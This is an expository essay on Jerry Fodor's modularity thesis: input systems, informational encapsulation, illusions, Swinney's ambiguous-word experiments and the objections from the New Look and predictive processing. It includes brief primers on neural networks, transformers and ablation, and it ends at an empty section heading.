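# Fodor's input systems and the search for modules in neural networks

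## Fodor's map of the mind and the parts of a neural network

Modularity of mind is the idea that a mind contains separate mechanisms, each with a narrow job and limited access to information in the rest of the mind. Its best-known version is in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) by the American philosopher Jerry Fodor. Fodor held that the senses and language depend on such mechanisms. He denied that belief and decision do, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor (1935—2017)* explains.

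Artificial neural networks now do some of the work that Fodor gave to these mechanisms, such as labelling the objects in a picture or processing a sentence. It is hard to tell whether a trained network has parts like those Fodor found in perception. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) think brain science and AI research share this difficulty. In both brains and networks, complex behaviour arises from mechanisms spread over a huge number of small parts, and nothing labels what each part does.

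### Transducers, input systems and central systems

Fodor presents his book as a study of faculty psychology, the view that explaining mental life takes many fundamentally different kinds of mechanism. He distinguishes two senses of the word "faculty". One is a body of information, and the linguist Noam Chomsky mainly has this sense in mind when he describes an innate language organ, which holds information about possible human languages. The other is a mechanism identified by its typical effects, such as short-term memory. People can repeat a list of about seven nonsense syllables after one presentation. The natural guess is that they rely on a device of limited capacity, and nobody explains the effect by an inner rule to learn seven items and forget the rest. Fodor's modules are mechanisms, though a mechanism may well have a body of information stored inside it.

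Fodor sorts the mechanisms of the mind into three kinds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) describes them in the order that information passes through them. A transducer turns the energy striking a sensory surface, such as the retina, into signals that the mind can compute with, without adding or removing information. An input system uses those signals to infer a description of things in the world. Central systems use such descriptions to form beliefs and make plans, and pass their results to the systems that produce behaviour.

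Suppose someone looks out of a window and sees a dog. The retina turns the light into nerve signals, and the visual input system uses those signals to identify a dog on the lawn. The person then concludes that the gate must be open and that somebody should ring the neighbour. These conclusions come from the central systems, which can draw on anything the person knows.

An input system takes the proximal stimulus, which is the pattern of energy at the sense organ, and produces a representation of the distal object, which is the thing in the world that caused it. A round plate on a table casts an oval image on the retina, and the oval changes as the viewer moves even though the plate does not. Fodor (1985), in *Precis of The Modularity of Mind*, argues that we need input systems because the stimulus varies far more than the world does, and most of that variation is irrelevant to the organism.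 On his account, perception filters out the irrelevant variation before thought begins.

An input system needs some information of its own to draw its inferences. For vision, Fodor (1988) suggests the geometry that relates three-dimensional objects to the two-dimensional images they project. Even with this geometry, the inference from image to object is nondemonstrative, meaning that its premises support its conclusion without guaranteeing it. For example, a tilted round plate and an upright oval one can project the same image. Fodor holds that the system settles such cases by testing hypotheses against a limited body of data.

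Fodor counts language as an input system, though most people would group it with thought rather than with eyesight, because understanding speech poses the same kind of problem as seeing. The sound wave that reaches the ear differs from speaker to speaker and from room to room, and the listener has to recover its distal cause, namely the speaker's intention to produce a sentence of a certain type. A mechanism that gets from the sound to the sentence therefore does for speech what vision does for the plate, using a grammar instead of geometry. The central systems handle the separate question of whether to believe the sentence.

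### The nine marks of a module

Fodor's thesis about input systems is that they are modules, and he characterises a module by nine features. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives them in his original order and supplies most of these examples:

1. Domain specificity: the system handles a narrow range of inputs. A mechanism for recognising faces does nothing with sentences.
2. Mandatory operation: the system runs whenever its stimulus appears, whatever the person wants. A native speaker of English cannot hear spoken English as mere noise.
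3. Limited central accessibility: only the end product reaches consciousness. A listener can report what a sentence meant, but not the stages of sound and grammar analysis that led there.
4. Fast processing: the work takes about half a second or less. People who repeat speech aloud while they listen to it lag some 250 milliseconds behind, which is roughly one syllable.
5. Informational encapsulation: the system cannot use relevant information that is held elsewhere in the mind. A parser, the mechanism that works out sentence structure, has the sound and its own grammar to go on, and nothing the listener may know about the speaker's character.
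6. Shallow outputs: the results are fairly general and cheap to compute. Vision may deliver "dog" or "chair", but not "proton".
7. Fixed neural architecture: the system has its own circuitry. A brain area known as MT is a candidate for the detection of motion.
8. Characteristic breakdown patterns: damage produces specific losses. People with prosopagnosia fail to recognise faces and may be cognitively normal otherwise.
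9. Characteristic pace and sequence of development: children reach the stages of language on much the same schedule everywhere, with single words at about 12 months and complex grammar at about 24.

Several of these marks need qualification. Domains are usually narrower than whole senses. Fodor's own candidates include colour perception, the analysis of visual shape and the recognition of voices. A system's own circuitry must be fairly limited in extent, though it may lie in several places, and it must serve only that system. The exact meaning of shallowness is unclear, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Some writers take it to rule out concepts, which is hard to reconcile with Fodor's view that vision can output "dog". The ninth mark amounts to a claim of innateness, on which the environment triggers a development whose course the organism already determines, and learning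 in the ordinary sense plays little part.

A system does not need all nine marks to count as a module. It needs to be modular "to some interesting extent", which means having most of the marks to an appreciable degree. Fodor calls encapsulation essential and treats the others as properties that tend to accompany it, so a fast, specialised mechanism with access to everything the organism knows would lack the essential mark. He gives encapsulation this status because it partly explains the rest. A system that uses less information has less to compute, so it can be fast and produce its outputs with little computation. A system that has no access to a person's goals will run whether or not the person wants it to.

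### Encapsulation and cognitive impenetrability

Fodor describes a module as "a special-purpose computer with a proprietary database" that meets two conditions. Its operations have access only to that database and the current stimulus, and it lacks access to at least some information that another cognitive process can use. Without the second condition the notion would be empty, because a system whose database held everything the organism knows would qualify.

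An encapsulated system thus draws on some background information, which places Fodor's modules between perception that draws on none and perception that draws on all of it. The definition also depends on what counts as an input. If everything a system looked up while it worked counted as input, every system would use only its inputs and its own store, and so would be trivially encapsulated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy excludes that reading. It also contrasts encapsulation, which restricts the flow of information into a system, with limited accessibility, the third mark on the list, which restricts the flow out.

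Cognitive impenetrability, a term from the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn, is a narrower property. A system is cognitively impenetrable if the contents of central memory, especially beliefs and desires, do not directly influence its operations. An encapsulated system must be impenetrable, since a system closed to everything outside it is closed to beliefs too, but an impenetrable system need not be encapsulated. In the McGurk effect, people watch a video of a mouth saying "ga" while the soundtrack plays "ba", and they hear "da". Speech perception may well ignore what these people believe about the video, in which case it is impenetrable. But it draws on information from the eyes, so a purely auditory system for speech would not be encapsulated.

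One could reply that the speech system includes both senses and is encapsulated once we draw its boundary correctly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows that reply for this case. Whether a system counts as encapsulated therefore depends on where we first decide it ends.

### Units, weights and training

An artificial neural network is a large calculation that consists of many small and similar steps. The smallest part is the unit, or artificial neuron. It receives some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function:

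output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

Here the x's are the incoming numbers, the w's are the weights and b is the constant. A common choice for f turns every negative sum into zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. The output is the unit's activation. Units are arranged in layers, and in the simplest networks each layer takes its inputs from the layer before it.

Weights and activations are easy to confuse. The weights stay fixed after training, while the activations change with every picture or sentence the network processes.

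The weights start out as random numbers, and training adjusts them. A program feeds the network an example, measures how far its output is from the desired one, works out which small change to each weight would reduce the error, and makes all those changes at once. It repeats this many times. The builders choose the layout and the measure of error, but not the individual weights. As He and colleagues note, a network with random weights can already do some useful computation, but networks have to learn most of what they can do.

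A layer may represent information in combinations of units rather than in single units. In a layer of two units with activations a and b, for example, one piece of information might lie in the sum a + b and another in the difference a − b, so that neither unit alone would reveal either of them. Such a combination is a direction in the layer's activity, and a set of directions spans a subspace. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out how a network's internal parts produce its behaviour, use "feature" to mean a meaningful representation inside a network, such as a detector of edges or of ears, and "circuit" to mean a group of features connected by weights. He and colleagues caution that features do not correspond perfectly to single units, because one unit may respond to several unrelated things.

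### The transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a list of numbers. The model then revises these lists layer by layer and uses the final list at the last position to compute a probability for every possible next token.

Each layer has two main components. The first is attention, which moves information between positions in the text and has little to do with attention in the psychological sense. For each token, the model computes how well that token matches itself and each earlier one, turns the scores into proportions that add up to one, and gathers information from those tokens in those proportions. In "the keys to the cabinet are", for example, the calculation at "cabinet" might draw heavily on "keys", so that the model can predict "are" rather than "is". A layer usually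 runs many such calculations in parallel, each called an attention head. The second component is a small network of ordinary units, which works on each position separately.

Neither component replaces the list of numbers it receives. Each one reads the list, computes something and adds the result back:

new state = old state + what the component computed

This running total is the residual stream. Each token position has its own, which runs through every layer of the model. Later components at that position read the accumulated sum, which includes whatever earlier components added, unless a component in between cancelled it.

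### Ablation and double dissociation

A list of parts and connections does not by itself show what the parts do, so researchers also intervene on them. He and colleagues mention the worm *C. elegans*. Biologists have mapped all of its neurons and connections, but the map was not enough to explain how the nervous system produces the worm's behaviour.

Ablation means switching off part of a network to see which abilities suffer. The part may be a unit, an attention head, a whole layer or a direction in the residual stream. The simplest method sets its activations to zero. Because the part may rarely be at zero in normal use, some researchers use its average activation over many inputs instead. With either method, researchers then give the network the same tests as before and compare the scores.

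Neuropsychologists reason similarly from brain injuries. When damage impairs one ability but spares another, they call the result a single dissociation. If switching off one group of units cut a model's arithmetic score from 90% to 40% but left its grammar score at 95%, the group might be a part for arithmetic. But the two abilities might also share the same machinery, and arithmetic might be the more fragile one, in which case damage almost anywhere would harm it first.

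In a double dissociation, damage to one part of a system impairs one ability but not another, and damage to a different part does the reverse. If switching off a different group of units cut the grammar score to 50% and left arithmetic at 90%, fragility alone could not explain both results. An example in people would be one patient with achromatopsia (total colour blindness after brain damage) who still sees movement and another with akinetopsia (the loss of motion vision) who still sees colour. Neuropsychologists take this pattern as evidence that the two abilities rely on at least partly separate mechanisms. They depend on injuries caused by strokes and accidents, usually in different people, whereas a researcher can choose which part of a network to damage, undo the damage, and then damage another part of the same network.

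## Fodor's view: input systems test hypotheses on limited data

On pages 68 to 71 of *The Modularity of Mind*, Fodor describes perception in terms that philosophers usually reserve for science. An input system takes in data and computes how well they support different hypotheses about what caused them. On this view, encapsulation is a limit on the data the system can use.

### Projection and confirmation

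Fodor's main example is the recognition of words in speech. The information the ear supplies about a stretch of sound fits more than one sequence of words. In rapid speech, for example, "recognise speech" sounds much like "wreck a nice beach". The listener therefore gets from the sound to the words by nondemonstrative inference, in which the evidence does not guarantee the conclusion.

To make that inference, the system needs a set of candidates. Fodor takes these to be sequences of words from the listener's mental lexicon, the store of words the listener knows. He calls producing these candidates the projection of hypotheses. The set is enormous because words combine freely, but the listener's vocabulary limits it. Someone who does not know the word "quoll", for example, will not hear a sentence as one about a quoll, however clearly the speaker pronounces it.

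The system also needs a way to rank the candidates. Fodor describes the mechanism as the realisation of a confirmation function, which we can write as

c(h, e)

where h is a hypothesis, e is a body of data, and the value is the degree to which e supports h. If h₁ is "recognise speech", h₂ is "wreck a nice beach" and e is the sound, the system should settle on h₁ when c(h₁, e) is the larger value. Fodor proposes the same scheme for the other input systems, with different hypotheses and different data.

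Encapsulation restricts e. For speech, e contains only the sound, a grammar and a lexicon, which Fodor describes as "considerably less than the organism may know" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Domain specificity restricts h, since it limits the range of questions a system can answer. A system could have one restriction without the other. For example, a trader whose only task is to forecast the price of wheat has a very narrow question, but may consult anything from rainfall to wars to answer it.

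Shimon Ullman's work on vision offers a second case. He studied how a viewer could recover an object's shape from its motion. Suppose someone fixes a few small lights to an object in a dark room and films it as it turns. Each frame records each light's horizontal and vertical position, but not its distance. A single frame therefore fits infinitely many arrangements in depth, and so does the whole film if the lights can move independently of one another.

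The ambiguity nearly disappears if the object is rigid, so that the distances between the lights never change. Longuet-Higgins (1991), in *A method of obtaining the relative positions of 4 points*, states Ullman's theorem that three views of four rigidly arranged points, not all in one plane, determine the arrangement and the orientations of the views relative to one another, except for a reflection in the image plane. The reflection remains because a shape and its mirror image in depth can produce the same frames if they turn in opposite directions. The theorem assumes orthogonal projection, which discards each point's distance, so objects do not shrink as they recede.

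In Fodor's terms, the hypotheses here are arrangements of points in space, and e consists of the positions of the points in three frames plus the assumption of rigidity. The calculation does not depend on what the object is or on anything else the viewer knows about it. Viewers can know that moving dots lie on a flat computer screen and still see a solid object turning.

Ullman's theorem proves that a very small body of data can be enough, but not that human vision uses exactly this data. People can see depth in displays with fewer than three views or four points, so their visual systems must rely on assumptions besides rigidity.

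### "Bear" and "pear"

A numerical example illustrates what encapsulation would change. Suppose a hearer catches a word that could be "bear" or "pear", and the sound favours "bear" by 0.6 to 0.4. The hearer is in an orchard, where people talk about pears much more than bears, so before hearing the word, the hearer would have given "bear" a probability of 0.05 and "pear" 0.95.

An encapsulated speech system has no access to the fact that the hearer is in an orchard. It scores the words on the sound alone and reports 0.6 for "bear". The central systems then combine this report with what the hearer knows about the setting. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, tells them to multiply each word's support from the sound by its prior probability, and then to divide the result for "bear" by the total for both words:

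(0.6 × 0.05) / (0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.95) = 0.03 / 0.41 ≈ 0.07

The hearer concludes that the speaker almost certainly said "pear".

In a penetrated system, e includes the facts about the orchard from the start. The speech system does the same multiplication itself and outputs 0.07 directly. The hearer again concludes that the speaker said "pear", with the same confidence as before.

Both kinds of system lead to the same final belief, so asking people what they think the speaker said cannot reveal which kind they have. Before reaching that belief, a hearer with an encapsulated system briefly represents "bear" as the likelier word, which a hearer with a penetrated system never does. Experimenters therefore have to measure something in the short interval between the sound and the judgement.

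The two results match only because the encapsulated system passes on its degree of confidence. If it passed on only the winning word, the central systems would have no measure of how probable that word was, and so no basis for deciding how far to revise it. Penetration creates a different risk if the central systems receive the figure of 0.07 without any sign that it already includes the setting. They might then apply the orchard's odds a second time, which would lower the probability of "bear" to about 0.004.

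### Between the reflex and the chess move

Fodor's case for encapsulation begins with reflexes, which Fodor considers unintelligent because they involve no inference and are unaffected by what the organism believes and wants. If an old friend jabs a finger towards your eye, you blink, even if you are certain that this friend would never hurt you. Choosing a chess move, by contrast, requires inference and depends on what the player believes about the opponent and whether the player wants to win. Fodor's thesis is that perception involves inference, as choosing a chess move does, but, like the blink, cannot draw on much of what the person knows.

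Fodor thought many psychologists missed this combination because of a tempting argument. A percept contains more information than the stimulus that prompts it, so the perceiver must add some by inference. Inferences need premises, and some of these must come from background knowledge. Perception therefore draws on background knowledge, which means it is cognitively penetrated.

Fodor replies that this conclusion can be read in two ways. The argument does establish that perception has access to some information beyond the stimulus, but not that it has access to anything the person knows. Perception might be able to use none of a person's background information, some of it or all of it. The need for premises rules out the first option. Fodor thinks the persistence of illusions makes access to some of the information more likely than access to all of it.

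This is a modest conclusion, because "some" could be almost any amount. A visual system that could consult everything a person knew except one telephone number would fit the second arrangement. Fodor asks how much of our knowledge and desire affects how we see, and says that illusions suggest "at most, less than all of it". He needs more evidence to show that the excluded part is large.

### Illusions and the pushed eyeball

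Fodor's best-known example is the Müller-Lyer illusion. Two lines have the same length, but the one with reversed arrowheads at its ends looks longer than the one with ordinary arrowheads. It still looks longer to a person who has measured both lines and knows they are equal. Wanting the illusion to go away does not make it go away either.

A careful measurement with a ruler is nearly conclusive, so a system that could use it should give almost no support to the hypothesis that the lines differ. The persistence of the illusion therefore suggests that the measurement never enters the calculation. A weak belief would not support the same inference, because sensory evidence might outweigh it even in a penetrated system.

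In another example of Fodor's, a person closes one eye and gently pushes the other eyeball with a finger, and the whole scene appears to jump. When the same person looks from left to right, the image also slides across the retina, but the scene seems to stay still. The usual explanation is that when the brain sends a command to the eye muscles, it also sends a copy to the visual system, which uses the copy to discount the movement of the image. A finger moves the eye without any such command. The person knows that the finger is moving the eye and that the room is still, but the scene appears to jump anyway.

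The pushed eyeball shows in more detail than the Müller-Lyer lines which information the visual system can use. The system evidently uses some information that does not come from the retina. It can take the eye's movement into account when the muscle commands signal it, but not when the person merely knows about it, as one would expect if the system had a few fixed sources of information, as Fodor proposes.

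David Caplan of the Montreal Neurological Institute, in a commentary printed with Fodor's article, proposes a different reason why input systems look closed. He argues that even if every piece of knowledge could influence the analysis of a sentence's grammar, almost none of it would bear on the grammar, so general knowledge would make little difference in practice. On his view, the nature of grammatical representations explains the apparent encapsulation, so no special barrier is needed.

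Caplan's proposal is plausible for grammar. It fits the Müller-Lyer illusion less well, because a ruler measurement is directly relevant to which line is longer, and vision still does not use it. But the famous illusions are a selective sample, since textbooks are unlikely to include an illusion that disappears as soon as people learn the truth. These illusions show that some visual processes cannot use some beliefs, but not how common this is in vision, let alone in language.

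### Surprises and panthers

Fodor also argues that encapsulation would benefit an organism. Animals need to see what is in front of them, including things they did not expect, and an animal that instead sees what it hopes or assumes is there may not live long.

Suppose that a bear really has wandered into the orchard, and someone shouts "bear" so clearly that the sound favours it by 0.95 to 0.05. An encapsulated system reports 0.95. A penetrated system that starts from the orchard's odds reports

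(0.95 × 0.05) / (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95) = 0.5

so the hearer's expectations exactly cancel an almost perfect signal.

This example favours encapsulation less strongly than it seems to, because the other hearer's central systems would also bring the 0.95 down to 0.5 if they did the calculation. The uncorrected report must therefore be useful before they correct it. It might make the hearer jump or look round, or give the hearer a reason to reconsider how rare bears are in this orchard. Fodor has something like the first benefit in mind. He thinks perceptual systems respond readily, producing some false alarms for the sake of large gains, and that slower, better-informed central systems correct the errors.

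Fodor argues that limiting the data available to an input system makes it faster. A person who may be looking at a panther needs to identify it quickly, but knows many things about panthers that don't help. One of Fodor's examples is that his grandmother abhors them. A system with access to all of this knowledge would have to search through it, or at least work out which parts were worth considering, and either would take time. A small database that contains only what helps to identify things by sight avoids both.

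But a system can have access to a large store of information without searching all of it. A reader with a good catalogue can find one book among a million in a few minutes. Similarly, a perceptual system might have access to everything the person knows and retrieve only what is likely to matter. Background knowledge could even save time, since someone who knows that a panther drinks at a certain pool every evening may need only a glimpse to recognize the animal there.

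The need for speed is therefore a good reason for a system to consult little information on any one occasion. Fodor needs a stronger conclusion, because he defines a module as a system whose access to background information is limited, relatively rigidly and permanently, by the architecture of the mind. A fast system with a good catalogue would not meet that definition.

### What counts as a counterexample

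Fodor accepts that context affects what people say they hear, since everyone agrees that perception and thought interact somewhere. The dispute is about where they interact. For Fodor, a top-down effect, in which higher-level information changes lower-level processing, counts against encapsulation only if information from outside the input system affects processing within it. He turns this rule into three conditions on experiments.

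First, the information must come from outside the system's own database. People hear real words more accurately than made-up ones, but this is consistent with Fodor's view because the language system can consult the lexicon in its own grammar. Information may flow from higher to lower levels as long as it stays within the system. He can explain some cases of phoneme restoration in the same way. In the standard demonstration, an experimenter replaces the first "s" in "legislatures" with a cough, and listeners hear the word as complete. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a list of English words might be enough to fill this gap, although this explanation works less well where several words would fit.

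The second condition is that the effect must be perceptual. It must not arise after perception or be merely a criterion shift, a change in how much evidence people require before they give a certain answer. Suppose an experimenter plays 100 noisy recordings of "pear" and 100 of "bear". In a bare room, hearers answer "pear" to 70 of the pears and 30 of the bears. In an orchard, they answer "pear" to 85 of the pears and 50 of the bears. The usual measure of how well people can tell two signals apart, d′, hardly changes (1.05 in the room and 1.04 in the orchard), so the orchard has made them readier to answer "pear" to either word without helping them hear the difference.

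This second condition is hard to apply because a criterion shift may occur inside the speech system or in a later decision, and listeners' answers alone do not distinguish the two. In the earlier example, the penetrated system added the orchard's odds to the evidence from the sound. In an experiment like the one just described, that would also make listeners readier to answer "pear", with no change in d′. Caplan makes a related complaint about phoneme restoration, which Fodor had set aside partly because analyses of this kind traced it to response bias. Caplan asks where else the effect could operate. The meaning of a sentence cannot reveal which sound reached the ear. At most, it can make a word more likely, so that the listener accepts it on less evidence from the sound.

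The third condition is that the affected system must be the one people normally use for the task. Fodor's example is that, in heavy noise, people understand words that are easy to guess from the rest of the sentence better than other words. Listeners may be working out the words from the fragments they caught, which may have little to do with how they hear ordinary speech.

These conditions shape Fodor's treatment of predictability. Psychologists often measure how predictable a word is by leaving it out of a sentence and counting how many people supply it, and listeners tend to deal with predictable words more easily. Fodor notes that when a sentence is implausible, the hearer may analyse the words at the usual speed and then hesitate because it is hard to believe that anyone would say such a thing. The advantage for predictable words therefore need not mean that listeners use the meaning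 of the sentence to work out what is coming. He thinks the issue is usually whether perception uses background information to predict its input, and his answer is "almost never".

The first of these conditions risks making encapsulation impossible to refute, because whenever some piece of information turned out to affect perception, a defender could add it to the module's database. To avoid this, the defender has to say in advance what the database contains. A language system's database could reasonably include a grammar and a lexicon, but not facts about orchards. Fodor accepts that an experiment could meet all three conditions and prove him wrong, but in 1985 he knew of very few for which anyone even claimed this.

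### Swinney's ambiguous words

To settle the matter, an experimenter has to find out what the language system is doing before the listener reaches a judgement. In 1979 the psychologist David Swinney published an experiment that came close to doing this, and Fodor relied on it heavily. The experiment used words with two meanings, such as "bug", which can mean an insect or a hidden microphone.

An earlier experiment by Swinney and David Hakes had produced evidence against encapsulation. People listened to sentences and pressed a button when they heard a word that began with a certain sound. The blog post *Swinney* (2013) explains the method with a sentence about a man who finds several bugs "in the corner of his room". Listeners respond more slowly to the "c" of "corner" after "bugs" than after "insects", presumably because the ambiguous word takes more work to process. When the sentence mentioned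 "spiders, roaches, and other bugs", the delay vanished, as if listeners had never retrieved the "hidden microphones" meaning of "bugs".

Cutler and Norris describe the result as evidence that a strong enough context can settle the choice while the listener is still retrieving the word. The context has to virtually predict one meaning, as "baseball" does for "bat". They also report a doubt about the method, because Mehler, Segui and Carey found in 1978 that people respond faster when the word before the target is longer, and "insects" is longer than "bugs". Swinney also worried that the button press might come too late, after listeners had retrieved both meanings and discarded one.

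He therefore needed a task he could time more precisely, so he used priming, in which one word speeds up the recognition of a related word. Swinney, Onifer and colleagues (1979), in *Semantic facilitation across sensory modalities in the processing of individual words*, had found that a spoken word can prime a written one. After people heard a word, they were quicker to decide that a string of letters on a screen was a real word if it was related to the one they had heard.

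In the main experiment, people listened to a sentence while letters appeared on a screen, and they had to decide as quickly as possible whether the letters spelled a word. One sentence mentioned spiders, roaches and other bugs. According to the blog post *Swinney*, the words shown with it were "ant", "spy" and "sew". "Ant" fits the meaning the sentence requires, "spy" fits the other meaning of "bug", and "sew" fits neither, so it provides a baseline.

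Onifer and Swinney (1981), in *Accessing lexical ambiguities during sentence comprehension*, report that when the letters appeared just as the ambiguous word ended, people responded faster to words related to either meaning than to unrelated words. When the letters appeared four syllables later, or roughly one second at a normal speaking rate, they responded faster only to words related to the meaning that fit the sentence.

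By the time listeners heard "bugs", the sentence had made it quite clear that the bugs were insects. If that context had guided retrieval from the lexicon, "spy" should have had no advantage at either moment. Swinney's result fits a system that retrieves every meaning of a word from its sound alone and leaves the choice to a later process. The bear and pear example needs the same kind of evidence, of a possibility that the context would soon eliminate. The parallel is imperfect, since "bug" has two meanings and one sound, whereas the hearer in the orchard is unsure which sound it was.

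Averaging across listeners could also have produced this pattern. Hogaboam and Perfetti suggested in 1975 that listeners check a word's meanings in order, starting with the most common, and stop when one fits. Many experiments used words whose two meanings are about equally common. With such words, some people might try "insect" first and stop there, while others try "microphone" first and have to go on. The average would then make it look as if all listeners retrieve both meanings, even though only some do.

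Onifer and Swinney tested this idea with 16 words that had one very common meaning and one rare one. In a preliminary survey, an average of 89% of people thought of the common meaning first. Forty students then heard these words in sentences that favoured one meaning or the other. An ordered search should stop at once when the sentence favours the common meaning, so words related to the rare meaning should have no advantage. But both meanings produced priming immediately after the word, whichever one the sentence favoured. In a second experiment, with a delay of 1.5 seconds, only the meaning that fit the sentence did.

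These results are evidence against the idea that context excludes unsuitable meanings from the start. They are weaker evidence that context has no early influence, because a suitable meaning could have a small head start while the unsuitable one is still active. Recordings of electrical activity in the brain give some reason to take this possibility seriously. *Words in context* reports that the effects of individual words and of the wider context follow a similar time course, and that context can weaken the effects of individual words. It concludes that retrieving a word and fitting it into its context partly depend on each other.

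In some experiments, context seems to help listeners recognise words. Fodor replies that associations between words could produce this effect. He pictures the mental lexicon as a web of connected entries. When a listener hears one word, activity spreads to connected entries and makes those words easier to recognise. After "spiders" and "roaches", the entry for "ant" may already be active. A bare list of the same words would have the same effect, but an experimenter might think that the listener is using the meaning of the sentence. The connections lie inside the lexicon, so the effect requires no information from outside the language system.

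The two explanations make different predictions when associations conflict with the meaning of the sentence, as in "The spider ran past the lamp in which the agent had hidden a bug". The association with "spider" favours the insect, while the meaning of the sentence favours the microphone. A system that relied only on associations would still prime "ant" somewhat at first, even though ants are irrelevant to the sentence. Similarly, in Swinney's experiment, the association between "bug" and "spy" led to priming of "spy" in a sentence about insects.

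However, people probably associate spiders with bugs because of what they have learned about spiders, so a rich enough set of associations would bring a good deal of general knowledge into the lexicon. Fodor could answer that these associations form slowly and do not change with what the listener believes at a given moment. The module would then contain traces of past knowledge but have no access to the listener's current beliefs. It would still be encapsulated as he defines the term, though not completely isolated.

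### Premises and built-in assumptions

A system can use background information as premises alongside the signal, as described so far, but it can also depend on an assumption without representing it anywhere. A bathroom scale turns the compression of a spring into a reading in kilograms. The reading is right only under the Earth's gravity, but nobody would conclude that the scale contains a premise about gravity and infers a person's mass from it.

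The same may be true of vision and rigidity. A program could recover the positions of four points from three views by solving equations that hold only for rigid objects. It would not have to store the premise that objects are rigid. If the visual system works like this, it does not use rigidity as evidence for a hypothesis. It may not compare hypotheses at all, since solving the equations could give the answer directly.

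Fodor leaves some room for this possibility when he writes that perceptual systems have access to "implicit or explicit" theories of how things in the world affect the senses. In the 1983 book he goes further and says that his talk of projection and confirmation does not commit him to any detailed theory of how perceptual systems operate. Different mechanisms could implement the same confirmation function, and some might look nothing like a list of hypotheses with scores.

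This remark answers the objection but makes the description less informative. If any device with suitable outputs counts as confirming hypotheses, the bathroom scale does too, and it becomes hard to say why a reflex does not. To keep the difference between perception and reflexes, Fodor needs a further requirement, such as internal states that stand for rival hypotheses and gain or lose support as the evidence changes. Swinney's experiment provides a little evidence of such states for words, because both meanings of "bug" were active for a short time before one faded. Ullman's theorem provides none for vision, since it concerns what the images determine and not how the brain uses them.

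Encapsulation concerns which information can change a system's output. An experimenter can test for it by varying what people know and checking whether their perception changes, without first deciding whether their visual systems represent the rigidity of objects or merely work well when objects are rigid.

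## The opposing view: belief reaches into perception

Long before Fodor wrote, psychologists were testing whether beliefs and desires change perception. In 1947 Jerome Bruner and Cecile Goodman asked children to judge the size of coins and of cardboard discs. The children judged the coins larger than discs of the same size, and poor children judged the coins larger than wealthy children did. The experiment launched the New Look, a movement that treated perception as continuous with thought.

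Firestone and Scholl, in *Cognition does not affect perception* (2016), report that later researchers could repeat the coin result only when people judged the coins from memory, and that interest had faded by the 1970s. Interest has since revived, and Firestone and Scholl counted more than 175 papers since 1995 reporting that desires, moods, actions or words alter what people see.

Fodor quotes a passage in which Bruner grants that the Müller-Lyer lines look unequal even to people who know they are the same length. Bruner thought such illusions mattered less than the inference involved in both perceiving and thinking.

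### Churchland and the slow route

The philosopher Paul Churchland defended a similar view in the 1980s because of its consequences for science. If astronomers' theories change what they see, two with rival theories may be unable to settle their dispute by looking. Fodor hoped that encapsulated perception would give both the same observations.

McCauley and Henrich (2006), in *Susceptibility to the Müller-Lyer Illusion*, follow the exchange in detail. Churchland argued that encapsulation would not make observation neutral, because a module has assumptions built into it that bias observation even if all humans share them. Fodor accepted this but needed observation to be neutral only between the theories that scientists consciously hold. An assumption built into everyone's eyesight does not favour Copernicus over Ptolemy.

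Churchland also denied that a new belief has to change perception at once, because people learn to see in new ways and learning takes time. McCauley and Henrich call an effect within seconds synchronic penetration and one that takes weeks or longer diachronic penetration. Churchland's best example of the slow kind is an experiment in which people wear lenses that turn the world upside down. They are disoriented at first but see more or less normally within a couple of weeks.

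Fodor agreed that the lenses change perception but thought this a special case. Bodies grow, so the brain must be able to readjust the link between vision and movement throughout life. He was less impressed by Churchland's example of musical training, because years of listening might change how music sounds even if the listener never learned any theory.

Each reply is reasonable, but together they make the thesis harder to test. McCauley and Henrich complain that Fodor's list of exceptions keeps growing, and they would like to know the principles behind it in advance.

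### Prediction errors and priors

Predictive processing supplies a mechanism for the continuity that Bruner and Churchland defended. The philosophers Andy Clark and Jakob Hohwy have done much to develop the theory. It describes the brain as a hierarchy in which low levels deal with small, fast-changing details such as edges, and higher levels deal with objects, scenes and events. Each level predicts the activity of the level below, which compares the prediction with what it receives and passes the difference, the prediction error, back up. The higher level then revises its hypothesis to reduce the error, and the cycle repeats until little error remains.

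For a single quantity, the revision looks like this:

new estimate = prediction + w × (input − prediction)

The weight w lies between 0 and 1 and reflects how reliable the input is compared with the prediction. Suppose a walker on a familiar lane expects a gate 10 metres ahead, but the light reaching the eye suggests 14 metres. On a clear day w might be 0.9, which gives an estimate of 13.6 metres, while in thick fog it might be 0.25, which gives 11 metres.

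The prediction works as a prior, an expectation held before the evidence arrives, like the hearer's expectation of pears in the orchard. In a predictive hierarchy, that expectation could travel down and change how the speech levels process the sound while it is still arriving. Clark concluded in 2013 that such findings make "the lines between perception and cognition fuzzy, perhaps even vanishing". Firestone and Scholl quote this remark as a sweeping example of the view they oppose.

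On this theory, beliefs should influence perception most when the sensory evidence is poor, as in the fog. Yet the Müller-Lyer lines look unequal in perfect light, even to a person who has just measured them. A defender can reply that expectations about lines and angles, built into the low levels of vision, outweigh the belief that the lines are equal. This may be right, but if defenders can set the weights after they know the result, the theory fits equally well whether the illusion persists or disappears.

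### When one sense changes another

In 2006, Jesse Prinz made the broadest philosophical case against Fodor's input systems. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued that perception and language rarely have the features of modules, citing evidence against encapsulation that one sense can influence another and that thought can influence perception.

His main example of one sense influencing another is the McGurk effect, in which a film of a moving mouth changes the syllable that people hear. A single speech system that takes in both sight and sound could plausibly explain it, but the double flash illusion is harder to explain this way. When Ladan Shams and her colleagues paired one flash of light with two beeps, people reported seeing two flashes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, there is no plausible candidate for a specialised system that covers both flashes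 and beeps.

Firestone and Scholl answer that the beeps have nothing to do with belief. The effect occurs in less than a tenth of a second, whether or not people want it to, so the whole process may take place within perception. This convincingly defends the boundary between perception and thought, but it gives less support to Fodor's claim that perception consists of several systems that are also closed to one another. If the beeps alter visual processing, then hearing influences vision, even if the person's beliefs influence neither.

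### The missing sound in "eel"

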